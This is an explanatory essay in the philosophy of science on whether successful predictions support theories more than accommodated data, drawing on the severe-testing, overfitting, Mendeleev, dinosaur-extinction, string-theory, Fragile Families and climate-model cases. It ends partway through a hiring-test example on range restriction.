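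Dellsén adds that Giere's position has absurd results when scientists revise a theory. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of observations, and scientists then modify it so that it also fits one more. They designed the new hypothesis to fit all the observations, so on Giere's view it has no support. The old hypothesis would still be strongly supported, even though it fits fewer observations.

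Mayo's own standard is the **severe test**. A test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Calculating the average is a severe test, even though it involves no prediction. Her historical example is from 1919, when British expeditions photographed stars during an eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported Einstein and a third seemed to contradict him. The astronomers discarded the third set after concluding that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right to support this explanation with evidence they already had, because the explanation had passed a severe test. Robert Hudson disputes whether the evidence of damage was good enough.

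Severity also explains why some accommodation deserves suspicion. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant-raising practices, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If researchers compare 20 practices with 10 traits, and each of the 200 comparisons has a 5 percent chance of producing a false correlation, they can expect 10 false correlations even if no practice has any effect. A hypothesis they choose because it has the strongest correlation has not passed a severe test. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently here. In the class-average example, she asks whether one hypothesis would fit if it were false, while in the infant study she asks whether a search would turn up some hypothesis that fits. Mayo replies that both are versions of one idea.

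Step 2 of the argument for the strict version is too strong, whichever of them is right about the definition, because known facts can expose an error in a hypothesis, even one built from those facts. Step 3 is better because it requires only that a hypothesis survive a test that could have exposed an error.

### Why prediction can still add support

Peter Lipton's explanation is that scientists who build a theory to fit known facts may fudge it. They know what result the theory has to give, so they may force it to fit even if this makes the theory worse. For example, chemists once thought that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. A scientist who predicts a result doesn't yet know it, so can't fudge the theory to match.

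Lipton argues that knowing a theory was built to fit the evidence remains a useful warning, because scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory has been fudged, especially when it is their own. He is answering the objection that other scientists can spot fudging by examining the theory itself, as with negative weight, which looks suspicious no matter who proposed it or when.

Hitchcock and Sober focus on **overfitting**, which means fitting a model so closely to the data that it captures random errors as well as the real pattern. Suppose a seedling grows exactly 2 centimetres a week, but each weekly measurement is off by 1 centimetre, too high one week and too low the next. After four weeks, a researcher could fit a straight line to the measurements or a cubic curve, which has enough adjustable numbers to pass through all four points exactly.

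| Week | True height (cm) | Measured height (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Cubic curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | not yet measured | 9.0 | −5 |

The cubic fits the measurements perfectly but predicts that the seedling's height will be minus 5 centimetres in the fifth week. The line fits less well, but its prediction is only 1 centimetre off.

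Statisticians can often detect overfitting without waiting for week five. The Akaike Information Criterion estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, which is 2 for the line and 4 for the cubic. If the researcher assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the cubic's better fit improves its score by 1.6 points relative to the line's, but its extra parameters worsen it by 2. The line's score is therefore better by 0.4 points.

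Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction matters only in some cases. If everyone can see both models and calculate their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If nobody knows how a researcher chose her model, its success with new data is evidence that she didn't overfit the old data. They take no position on which situation is more common in science.

Douglas and Magnus think successful prediction remains valuable even when the criterion is available, because it works only under certain assumptions. Machine learning gives another reason not to rely on simplicity alone. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that models that fit noisy training data exactly sometimes predict new data well. If a perfect fit to noisy data can be either harmless or disastrous, researchers have more reason to check the model on data it hasn't seen.

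John Worrall's explanation concerns free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves to be fixed by observation. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands. The bands support a particular wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave, and they typically provide no evidence for the wave theory itself. Howson's urn is similar, since the number of black tickets supports an estimate of the mixture only if the draws were random.

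Worrall's account counts some very old facts as predictions. People had known since ancient times that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally from Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit. For Worrall, the backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's basic idea and not Ptolemy's, although both men knew about it. Schindler objects that Worrall mixes two incompatible standards, sometimes asking whether the theorist used a fact to build the theory and sometimes whether the theory had a free parameter for it. The free-parameter standard is better here, because anyone can apply it without knowing how the theorist worked.

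Howson thought that ordinary probability could explain this without any special rule about prediction. Suppose two rival theories start out equally probable. One implies that a certain quantity is 7, and the other allows any whole number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. If scientists measure it and find 7, the theory that implied 7 becomes ten times as probable as its rival. Narrowing the rival to 7 doesn't help, because that version had only a tenth of the rival's probability to begin with. The date of the measurement doesn't affect the calculation.

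Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits a fact she didn't design it to fit, this is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. If she designed the theory to fit, the fit is not evidence about her aim. White calls this a strong form of predictivism, because even fully informed scientists can't be certain how reliable their methods and instruments are. But his argument still depends on some doubt about reliability, which makes it very close to Maher's. Though he explains why some doubt always remains, he doesn't show that prediction would matter without it.

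### The case for treating them alike

These explanations identify risks in accommodation, but they don't establish how often those risks cause scientists to make mistakes. Prediction also has risks. Dellsén argues that scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to make the data fit it, while someone who is accommodating data can change the hypothesis instead. He cites Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking a childhood vaccine to autism. Wakefield claimed that eight of 12 children had shown symptoms within three days of vaccination, when only one had. Scientists can also deceive themselves. After the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation in 1903, more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, although it doesn't exist.

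Dellsén uses a rule for updating on uncertain data. If H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the reported data are accurate, then:

new P(H) = P(H given D) × new P(D) + P(H given not-D) × new P(not-D)

Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 0.9 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If a reader is 98 percent sure that the data H was built to fit are accurate, the probability of H is about 0.89. If the same reader is only 90 percent sure of data that H predicted, because the researchers had a motive to cheat, the probability is 0.84.

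Dellsén thinks that prediction and accommodation usually both have advantages, and that there is no obvious way to tell which has the larger one. He concludes that for most practical purposes scientists might as well treat them as equal. But not knowing which advantage is larger is a poor reason to treat them as equal when scientists can find out more about the particular case. A scientist's motive to fake data that confirm a prediction matters much less if someone independent gathers the data. Le Verrier could not have faked the discovery of Neptune, because Galle made the observation in Berlin. Theorists who fit a theory to known facts may also be tempted to cheat, by leaving out awkward observations to keep the theory simple.

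Scientists can also reduce some of the risks by preregistration, which means publicly recording a hypothesis and an analysis plan before collecting data. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that predictivism justifies the practice, and that different kinds of predictivist have slightly different reasons to support it. Preregistration makes it harder to search through the results for a hypothesis that fits and then present it as a prediction. It wouldn't stop someone from inventing data, so it addresses only part of Dellsén's worry.

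### Mendeleev's periodic table

Predictivists often cite the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev. By the middle of the nineteenth century chemists knew more than 60 elements, and several had looked for patterns in their properties without much success. Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and noticed that similar properties recurred at intervals. He left gaps in his 1871 table for elements he said were undiscovered, and he described three of these in detail.

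Chemists were sceptical until Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which matched one of Mendeleev's descriptions. Nilson found the second predicted element, scandium, four years later. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before Winkler found the third, germanium.

Maher argues that only predictivism can explain why chemists became so much more confident. The 1871 table already covered 62 elements, and gallium and scandium added only two more. If predictions had no special value, those two should have made little difference to chemists' confidence.

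This argument is weaker than it looks, because some elements can provide more evidence than others. Mendeleev had described gallium in detail before it was discovered, and a new element would have been unlikely to match his description if the pattern were an accident. Finding gallium was therefore a severe test in Mayo's sense, while many of the original 62 elements had helped Mendeleev find the pattern. Gallium was both temporally novel and use-novel, so the case can't show which kind of novelty matters.

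Historians and philosophers disagree about what persuaded the chemists. Stephen Brush found no special preference for new predictions in several other episodes, but he thinks Mendeleev's predictions helped his table win acceptance. Eric Scerri and Worrall dispute this. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz report in *Introduction Novel Predictions* that Schindler thinks the new elements added support only by showing that facts about the elements really fit together when ordered by atomic weight. Howson and Allan Franklin denied that their analysis of the coin tosses applied to Mendeleev. Douglas and Magnus consider the question still open, partly because Mendeleev's theory both predicted new elements and accounted for a great many known facts.

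### What scientists and other people prefer

Schindler asked 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers whether correctly predicting new phenomena supports a theory more than, less than, or as much as explaining known phenomena.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
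| Known phenomena are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

The survey doesn't show why participants answered as they did. Someone who chose new phenomena might be a strong predictivist or might only suspect that theorists fudge. The participants were also volunteers answering a general question, and they might judge a particular theory differently.

In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023) gave 101 members of the public a story about two doctors. One heard a patient's symptoms, diagnosed a fictional disease and correctly predicted which three of 20 routine tests would come back positive. The other saw the test results before diagnosing a different fictional disease. On average, participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable. They also rated that doctor's diagnosis as more probable, but this difference was statistically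 significant in only one of the two analyses. When they explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured predicting the results, 13 favoured seeing them first and 59 had no preference.

There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests from 20, so the predicting doctor was very unlikely to have succeeded by guessing. Many of the 59 pointed out that both doctors had the same evidence, but it is often unclear whether these participants had dismissed the prediction or overlooked it. Some participants preferred the other doctor because they thought someone who had already made a prediction would look for confirmation, which is similar to Dellsén's argument. Defenders of predictivism therefore can't simply appeal to common sense, though these responses don't settle how much weight people ought to give to prediction.

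### How much weight to give a successful prediction

The evidential version is right to count facts a theory was built to fit as evidence, and to give successful predictions extra weight. How much extra weight should depend on what people know about how the theory or test was built. A prediction may add little if they can inspect the data, count the free parameters and see how many alternatives the researchers tried. It should count for much more if they have only a finished model and its author's word that it fits, provided the author recorded the prediction in advance and someone else checked it.

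If the Queensland researchers used crash data to choose the pass mark, those crashes can still support that choice, just as the draws from the urn support an estimate of the mixture. They are weaker evidence for the 25 percent difference in risk, which researchers should check on new drivers without changing the pass mark. For the same reason, it is better to commit to forecasts of an AI model's misbehaviour before anyone sees the outcomes.

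## Accepting scientific models that predict poorly, partly or not yet

Scientists often rely on theories and models that have made few successful predictions. Biologists explain how species arose with a theory that could not have predicted most of them. Some physicists trust string theory although no experiment has tested it. Sociologists use theories of family life that predict little about what will happen to a particular family, and governments base plans on climate models that are wrong in many details. The strict version of the requirement, that nobody should accept a theory before its predictions succeed, seems to rule out all four practices. Whether it does depends on what scientists accept in each case, on what grounds, and for what use.

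### Explaining what nobody could have forecast

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a good explanation could always have served as a prediction, a claim philosophers call the symmetry thesis. As Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, they thought that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can explain a cannonball's path by calculating it from Newton's laws and the ball's initial speed and angle, and the same calculation could have predicted the path beforehand.

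Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that a theory can explain events it couldn't have been used to predict. Evolutionary theory implies that if an area floods, animals that can swim are more likely to survive. A biologist who doesn't know that a flood is coming can't use this to forecast which animals will survive, but can use it afterward to explain why the swimmers did.

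Scriven also used the example of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis, even though the sensible prediction for anyone with syphilis is that they won't get paresis. Hempel replied that syphilis doesn't explain the disease any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. Hempel was right that the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why this patient fell ill when most people with syphilis don't, but it does explain why he fell ill when people without syphilis never do. Many evolutionary explanations are incomplete in the same way. Scriven concluded that the purpose of evolutionary biology lay "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction".

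The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave a more general reason why the history of life is hard to forecast. His *Historical Science* (1963) separates the unchanging properties of matter from the particular arrangements they act on. Gravity acts on every pendulum in the same way, but the Grand Canyon formed only once, from circumstances that can't recur. Biologists had proposed laws of evolution, such as "Allen's rule" that mammals adapting to colder climates develop shorter feet, but one biologist who considered this a law found that 36 percent of the mammals he studied were exceptions.

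So an explanation need not have been a forecast, but people still need a reason to believe it, because biologists can invent many stories about how an animal got its features. A common answer is that evolutionary theory predicts what people will find, though not what will evolve. Douglas, like Friedman, counts such claims about the past as predictions if the person making them doesn't yet know whether the evidence exists.

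Neil Shubin and his colleagues searched Arctic rocks of the age in which they expected to find a fossil from the transition between fish and four-legged animals. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with wrist-like bones in its fins. Six years later, other researchers reported footprints of four-legged animals in Polish rocks older than *Tiktaalik*. If they identified the footprints correctly, the transition began earlier than Shubin's team had assumed, and the team's prediction succeeded even though part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. Biologists revised the dates of the transition but still accept that four-legged animals evolved from fish.

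In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland (2011) thinks predictions like this do much less to persuade scientists than people suppose. Her main example is the extinction roughly 65 million years ago that killed the dinosaurs, along with an estimated 75 to 85 percent of all species. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star and a meteorite. Most doubted anyone would ever find out which was correct.

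Luis and Walter Alvarez then measured the iridium in the thin layer of clay that marks the extinction. Meteoritic dust brings iridium to Earth at a steady rate, and they wanted to work out how long the clay had taken to form, not to test the meteorite hypothesis. They found 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone above and below it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and comets, so a large impact could explain the excess. So could massive volcanic eruptions, which bring up material from deeper in the Earth. Geologists then found quartz grains in the clay with a fracture pattern they knew only from meteor craters and nuclear explosions. Most scientists were now convinced that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had hit the Earth.

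Cleland calls evidence like this a smoking gun, meaning a newly found trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do. She argues that even with today's knowledge, nobody could have deduced from the impact that the iridium would be there, because the meteorite might have contained little of it or geological processes might have scattered it.

The philosophers Derek Turner and Ben Jeffares objected that predictions matter more in historical science than Cleland allows. Some scientists' descriptions of their own work support this objection. Peter Ward said he was testing a prediction of the impact hypothesis when he looked for ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of the squid. If the impact killed them, their fossils should continue up to the clay. On the Spanish coast, the highest ammonite he could find was 10 metres below it. He later searched a short way up the coast in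 France and found plenty of ammonites right up to the clay.

Cleland replies that Ward's prediction was a vague guess that suitable fossils probably existed somewhere, so his failure in Spain didn't refute the hypothesis. She adds that the French fossils would have been just as significant if he had found them by accident. Moving to a new site after a disappointing result was legitimate here, although it can look like the biased searching that produces false correlations. Ammonites at the boundary in one place are enough to show that some were still alive at the end, while their absence in another place might only mean that they had died out locally.

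Cleland seems right about how these scientists reason, but the contrast with prediction seems smaller than she makes it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a geologist initially gives the impact hypothesis a 10 percent chance. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that geologists could still detect a worldwide layer of iridium if an impact occurred, and a 0.1 percent chance if it didn't. If she finds the layer, the probability of an impact rises from 10 percent to 97 percent. If she doesn't, it falls only to 7 percent. Finding the iridium is therefore close to decisive, even though someone certain of the impact would have thought it unlikely to be found.

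This also explains why scientists still take seriously the idea that a meteorite caused the much earlier Permian extinction, although they have found no comparable iridium layer from that time. Cleland doubts that anyone can put even rough numbers on forecasts like Ward's. The argument depends only on judging the trace to be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others.

The impact hypothesis therefore meets a modest form of the predictive requirement. It passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, and scientists had already proposed it before 1980, so they did not devise it to fit the iridium. They accepted it as a claim about one past event, and they use it to explain other traces and decide where to dig, but they cannot use it to forecast the next mass extinction.

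Cleland thinks the past is easier to work out than the future for a physical reason, which the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, debris, solidified magma and a crater, and geologists can infer the eruption from a tiny part of these traces. That is how they know about a huge eruption at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago. To forecast an eruption, they would need to know nearly all the conditions that jointly produce one.

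### When nobody can run the test

In string theory, the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Physicists hope the theory will combine gravity and quantum mechanics, but its distinctive effects should appear only at energies many orders of magnitude higher than existing experiments can reach. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because they have searched for an alternative that would also combine the two and have not found one.

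Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, try to show that a failed search of this kind can be evidence for a theory. Like van Fraassen, they ask whether a theory is empirically adequate (fits all observations, past and future), not whether it is true. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none.
2. They are more likely to find none if few alternatives exist than if many do.
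3. The fewer alternatives exist, the more likely it is that the theory scientists already have is empirically adequate.
4. The failed search therefore makes it more likely that the theory is empirically adequate.

An alternative has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. Two versions of a theory that differ only in the value of one parameter count as the same theory.

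Dawid and colleagues prove step 4 from five assumptions. First, the failed search bears on the theory only as evidence about the number of alternatives. Second, the difficulty of the problem is independent of that number. Third, extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, extra alternatives never make the existing theory more likely to be adequate. Fifth, scientists are unsure how many alternatives there are, and the number makes a real difference in at least one case.

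Let T be the claim that the theory is adequate and F the failed search. The proof shows that:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ × the sum, over all i, k and j, of d_j · y_i · y_k · (t_i − t_k) · (f_ij − f_kj)

Here y_i is the probability that there are i alternatives, and d_j is the probability that the problem has difficulty j. If there are i alternatives, t_i is the probability that the theory is adequate, and f_ij is the probability that a search at difficulty j fails. Neither bracket can be negative when i is smaller than k, or positive when i is larger, so their product is never negative. The last assumption makes at least one product positive, so the total is positive and F raises the probability of T. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it.

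The proof doesn't show that the increase is large. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that few alternatives exist. The theory has a 60 percent chance of being adequate if there are few, and a 10 percent chance if there are many. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of finding no alternative is:

| | Few alternatives | Many alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.8 | 0.1 |
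| Hard problem | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 20 percent to about 26 percent, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50 percent to 79 percent. If physicists already knew that the problem was hard, the theory's probability would rise only from 20 percent to 21 percent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science more than it supports the theory.

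They suggest estimating the number of alternatives from the record of similar theories. If theories from the same research programme have often made predictions that were later confirmed, there were probably few alternatives to them, and perhaps there are few to the new theory. Particle physicists believed from the 1980s that nothing could replace the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of elementary particles. In 2012, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found a Higgs particle, as those physicists had expected.

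The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to this way of defending string theory in *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (2014). They argue that alternatives may exist that physicists haven't found yet, that experiments have refuted attractive theories before, and that only testable theories should be called science. The possibility of undiscovered alternatives doesn't refute the theorem, which is only that a failed search raises the theory's probability. Their examples of refuted theories are a stronger objection. One is SU(5), a theory from the 1970s that unified three of the fundamental forces. Experiments ruled out the rate of proton decay it predicted. SU(5) came from the same tradition as the Higgs mechanism, so the record of similar theories depends heavily on which ones a physicist counts.

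Philosophers have also disputed the argument's assumptions. In an "empiricist note", van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that non-empirical evidence can support a theory. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the theorem assumes difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general version. Tushar Menon argues that the increase is significant only for someone who starts with implausible probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field. Physicists who disagree about how successful string theory's field has been will also disagree about whether those probabilities are reasonable.

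Step 1 has received too little attention in this exchange. If most physicists who could have found a rival to string theory were working on string theory itself, nobody has searched very hard, and the failure to find one is weak evidence. A physicist impressed by the argument therefore has a reason to want more people working on other approaches.

Physicists can also pursue string theory for the problems it might solve, without accepting it. The no-alternatives argument may help them decide what to pursue, but an increase in probability from 20 percent to 26 percent doesn't justify treating a theory as established. If physicists pursue the theory without announcing that it has been confirmed, they also avoid much of what Ellis and Silk object to.

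### Understanding families without predicting their lives

Sociologists can check their predictions within a few years, and sometimes find them poor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used a long-running study of families who had a child in large American cities around 2000. More than 750 journal articles had already drawn on the study.

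The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half of the families so that participants could build their models, and kept back the rest for scoring. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

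The organisers scored the predictions as follows:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score an R² of 1. Predicting the average for every family, calculated from the families whose outcomes participants could see, scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3 percent smaller.

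The organisers also built a simple model from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. The thousands of additional variables and the more complex methods therefore had little incremental validity.

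A different method would probably not have helped much. The teams used many techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams tended to do badly on the same families, typically those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or low grades. But the contest covered only six outcomes for one group of people, and other data might have allowed better predictions, since the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy.

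Salganik and colleagues describe three ways to reconcile these scores with the belief that researchers had learned a great deal from the data. The first is to measure understanding by prediction and conclude that researchers understand children's lives poorly. The second is to argue that understanding can come from accurate description or from knowing what causes what. The third is to hold that existing theories are correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why lives are so hard to predict.

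A small calculation supports the second view. Suppose a theory correctly claims that a certain hardship doubles a family's risk of eviction, from 5 percent to 10 percent, and that half of all families suffer it. Even with perfect data on which families suffer it, a model based on the theory would have an R² of less than 0.01. A city could prevent many evictions by acting on the theory, yet the theory would be nearly useless for predicting which families will lose their homes. Low scores therefore don't refute claims about causes and averages.

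They don't support those claims either, because the contest wasn't designed to test them. A sociologist who says a theory was never meant to predict individual lives still has to show that it gets something else right, such as the effect of a rent subsidy in a trial. The third view could eventually be tested too. Meteorologists have theories about why forecasts become less accurate further into the future. A similar theory of people's lives would have to identify in advance which outcomes should be easier to predict, and for whom.

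The dispute hardly matters to an official who wants to use such a model to decide which families to investigate. Salganik and colleagues recommend first checking whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for that use, and whether a complex model does better than a simple one or an expert. A theory that a city can reasonably accept when designing a housing policy may fail both checks when used to choose families for investigation.

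### Models of open systems

Governments use computer models to decide where to bury nuclear waste and how to respond to climate change. Officials often want assurance that someone has "verified" or "validated" the model first. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can give that assurance.

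To verify a model, in their sense, is to show that it is true. They think this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model requires a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every location, but scientists can measure this at only a few points, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock, which may be metres or kilometres wide. If the model's results then don't match observations, scientists may not be able to tell which assumption is wrong, as Duhem had pointed out about physics.

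Several models may also agree equally well with observations. Suppose a modeller doubles both how fast rain soaks into the ground and how easily water flows through the rock. The steady water levels in the model stay the same, so measuring levels in wells can't show which version is right. But water moves twice as fast in the doubled version, so anything leaking from a waste store would reach a river in half the time. Errors can also cancel out, letting a faulty model fit the data without anyone noticing.

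Hydrologists often try to guard against this by dividing their data in two, much like the usual protection against overfitting. They adjust the model until it fits one part, then check it against the other, which they call "verification". According to Oreskes and colleagues, the check typically fails, so the modellers adjust the model again until it fits both parts. The second part has then also been used for fitting. They suggest that such a model has only "forced empirical adequacy", a description that would reassure readers of a report on a waste site much less than "verified".

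Their argument against verification is correct, but it gives no special reason to distrust models, since they concede that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. Many models differ from other hypotheses because they have so many poorly known quantities to adjust, and because people use them to forecast conditions far outside the data. An error too small to matter over 20 years of records may become large over thousands of years.

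Oreskes describes a paradox in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*: the more processes modellers include to make a model realistic, the harder it becomes to know what a test of the model shows. Critics of Friedman who want economists to use more realistic assumptions face the same trade-off between realism and testability.

Oreskes and colleagues still consider models useful, mainly for helping people to think about a problem. They recommend describing how well a model fits in neutral terms, such as good or poor. Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, adds that "calling a model validated does not make it valid". Observations can confirm a model to some degree, and more strongly if they are numerous and varied.

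Ecologists also argued over the word "validation". Rykiel (1996) found that some modellers thought models could be validated, others that they could only be invalidated, and others that validation was impossible. He proposed that validating a model should mean showing that it is accurate enough for its intended use. That is a much more modest aim than showing that the model is true, but it leaves open how to determine whether a model is accurate enough.

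### Adequacy for purpose

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposes testing whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as projecting the rise in global average temperature to within half a degree. Testing whether a model is true, or even whether it fits all observations, makes little sense because climate scientists already know that their models contain false assumptions and get some observable things wrong. The same model may be adequate for projecting global temperature but inadequate for projecting rainfall in one valley.

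Friedman also restricted testing to the phenomena a theory is meant to explain, but Parker's approach requires scientists to ask whether a failure elsewhere casts doubt on the model. Clouds affect how much the planet warms, so a large error in a model's cloud cover counts against using it to project warming. A good match with past temperatures may also be weak evidence if modellers adjusted the model to produce it.

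*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed temperatures.

A climate model can't project temperature without an assumption about future emissions, which modellers have no special ability to forecast. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, showed too much warming largely because he assumed that the atmosphere would receive more methane and CFCs (refrigerant gases) than it did. Hausfather and his colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in the factors that drive climate, such as greenhouse gases. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

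Correcting the forecasts after the event was reasonable here because scientists had measured the gases independently of the temperatures, and the correction could have made a model look worse. It works like a separate test of one of Duhem's extra assumptions. A government choosing an emissions policy wants to know how much warming follows from a given level of emissions, so 14 out of 17 is the relevant figure. The 10 out of 17 is more relevant to someone who only wanted to know how warm 2020 would be.

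The earliest of these projections are especially good evidence, because their authors could not have fitted them to warming that had not yet happened. Extending the recent trend would not have worked as well in 1970, when global temperatures had been flat or falling slightly for about three decades. But "consistent" means only that the difference was within the statistical uncertainty, which can easily be true of a projection that covers few years. The record is also of global averages, so it provides little support for using the same models to plan one town's flood defences. It doesn't show that the models will remain accurate if the world becomes much warmer than it has been since 1970.

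The reasonable response differs from case to case, and in each there is some use that the evidence doesn't support:

| Theory or model | Reasonable response | Main grounds | Use the evidence doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU(5) in its original form | Reject | Experiments ruled out its rate of proton decay | Describing how the forces unify |
| String theory | Pursue without accepting | Problems it might solve, and no known rival | Serving as an established premise |
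| Meteorite impact | Accept on grounds other than forecasting | Explains the traces much better than its rivals | Forecasting extinctions |
| Theories of family life | Accept for claims about groups, where studies support them | Evidence about causes and averages | Picking out individual families |
| Climate models | Accept for a narrower use | Record of warming for given emissions | Detailed local forecasts |

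Judging a model by its purpose still requires it to predict well when that purpose is forecasting, even though scientists may keep a model that predicts many other things badly. The requirement applies to the quantity that someone intends to rely on, rather than to the whole model. For example, a claim that a model will project warming to within half a degree is itself a prediction, and usually a more precise one than the claim that the model is "realistic". An official choosing families to investigate faces a stricter requirement than a sociologist does, although both may use the same data.

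Predictive validity is less necessary, and sometimes unnecessary, when a model's purpose isn't forecasting. A model that helps students see how groundwater flows needs no record of forecasts. An explanation of a past extinction doesn't need one either, but it still has to hold up against evidence that could have contradicted it. Scientists can exploit this by defending a model as only an aid to thinking when its forecasts fail, and then quoting those forecasts to a government. To prevent this, they would have to state the model's purpose and the acceptable error before they see the results.

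For some purposes, nobody can collect a record of predictions in time. A nuclear waste store has to remain safe for many thousands of years, so regulators cannot wait to see whether the forecast was right. They can test parts of the model over shorter periods and study natural deposits where radioactive material has stayed in place for a very long time. Oreskes and colleagues count such evidence as partial confirmation. It is a better basis for a decision if engineers also design the store to stay safe when the model is wrong about how fast groundwater moves.

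## How tests of people and drugs are validated, and what weak prediction costs

Employers and drug companies can check their forecasts much sooner than the designers of a nuclear waste store. An employer knows within a year or two whether the people it hired do the job well, and a drug company eventually learns whether its drug helps patients. But they mostly see outcomes for the people they hired and the drugs they chose to develop, so it is hard to tell how good their tests are.

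### Seeing only the people who passed

Suppose a bus company wants to know whether a hazard perception test predicts which applicants will become good drivers. In a proper predictive study, the company tests every applicant, hires people without looking at the scores, rates their driving after a year, and correlates the ratings with the scores. The supervisors who rate the drivers must not know the scores, because they might give a driver a higher rating just for doing well on the test.

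Few companies do this in full. A company that thinks a test works doesn't want to hire people who failed it, so it ends up with ratings only for those who passed. This causes **range restriction**, which means that the people in the study vary less than the people the test is meant to sort, and the correlation usually looks weaker as a result. Suppose eight people apply and the company hires them all. A year later it ranks them from 1 (worst) to 8 (best):

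| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank after a year | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

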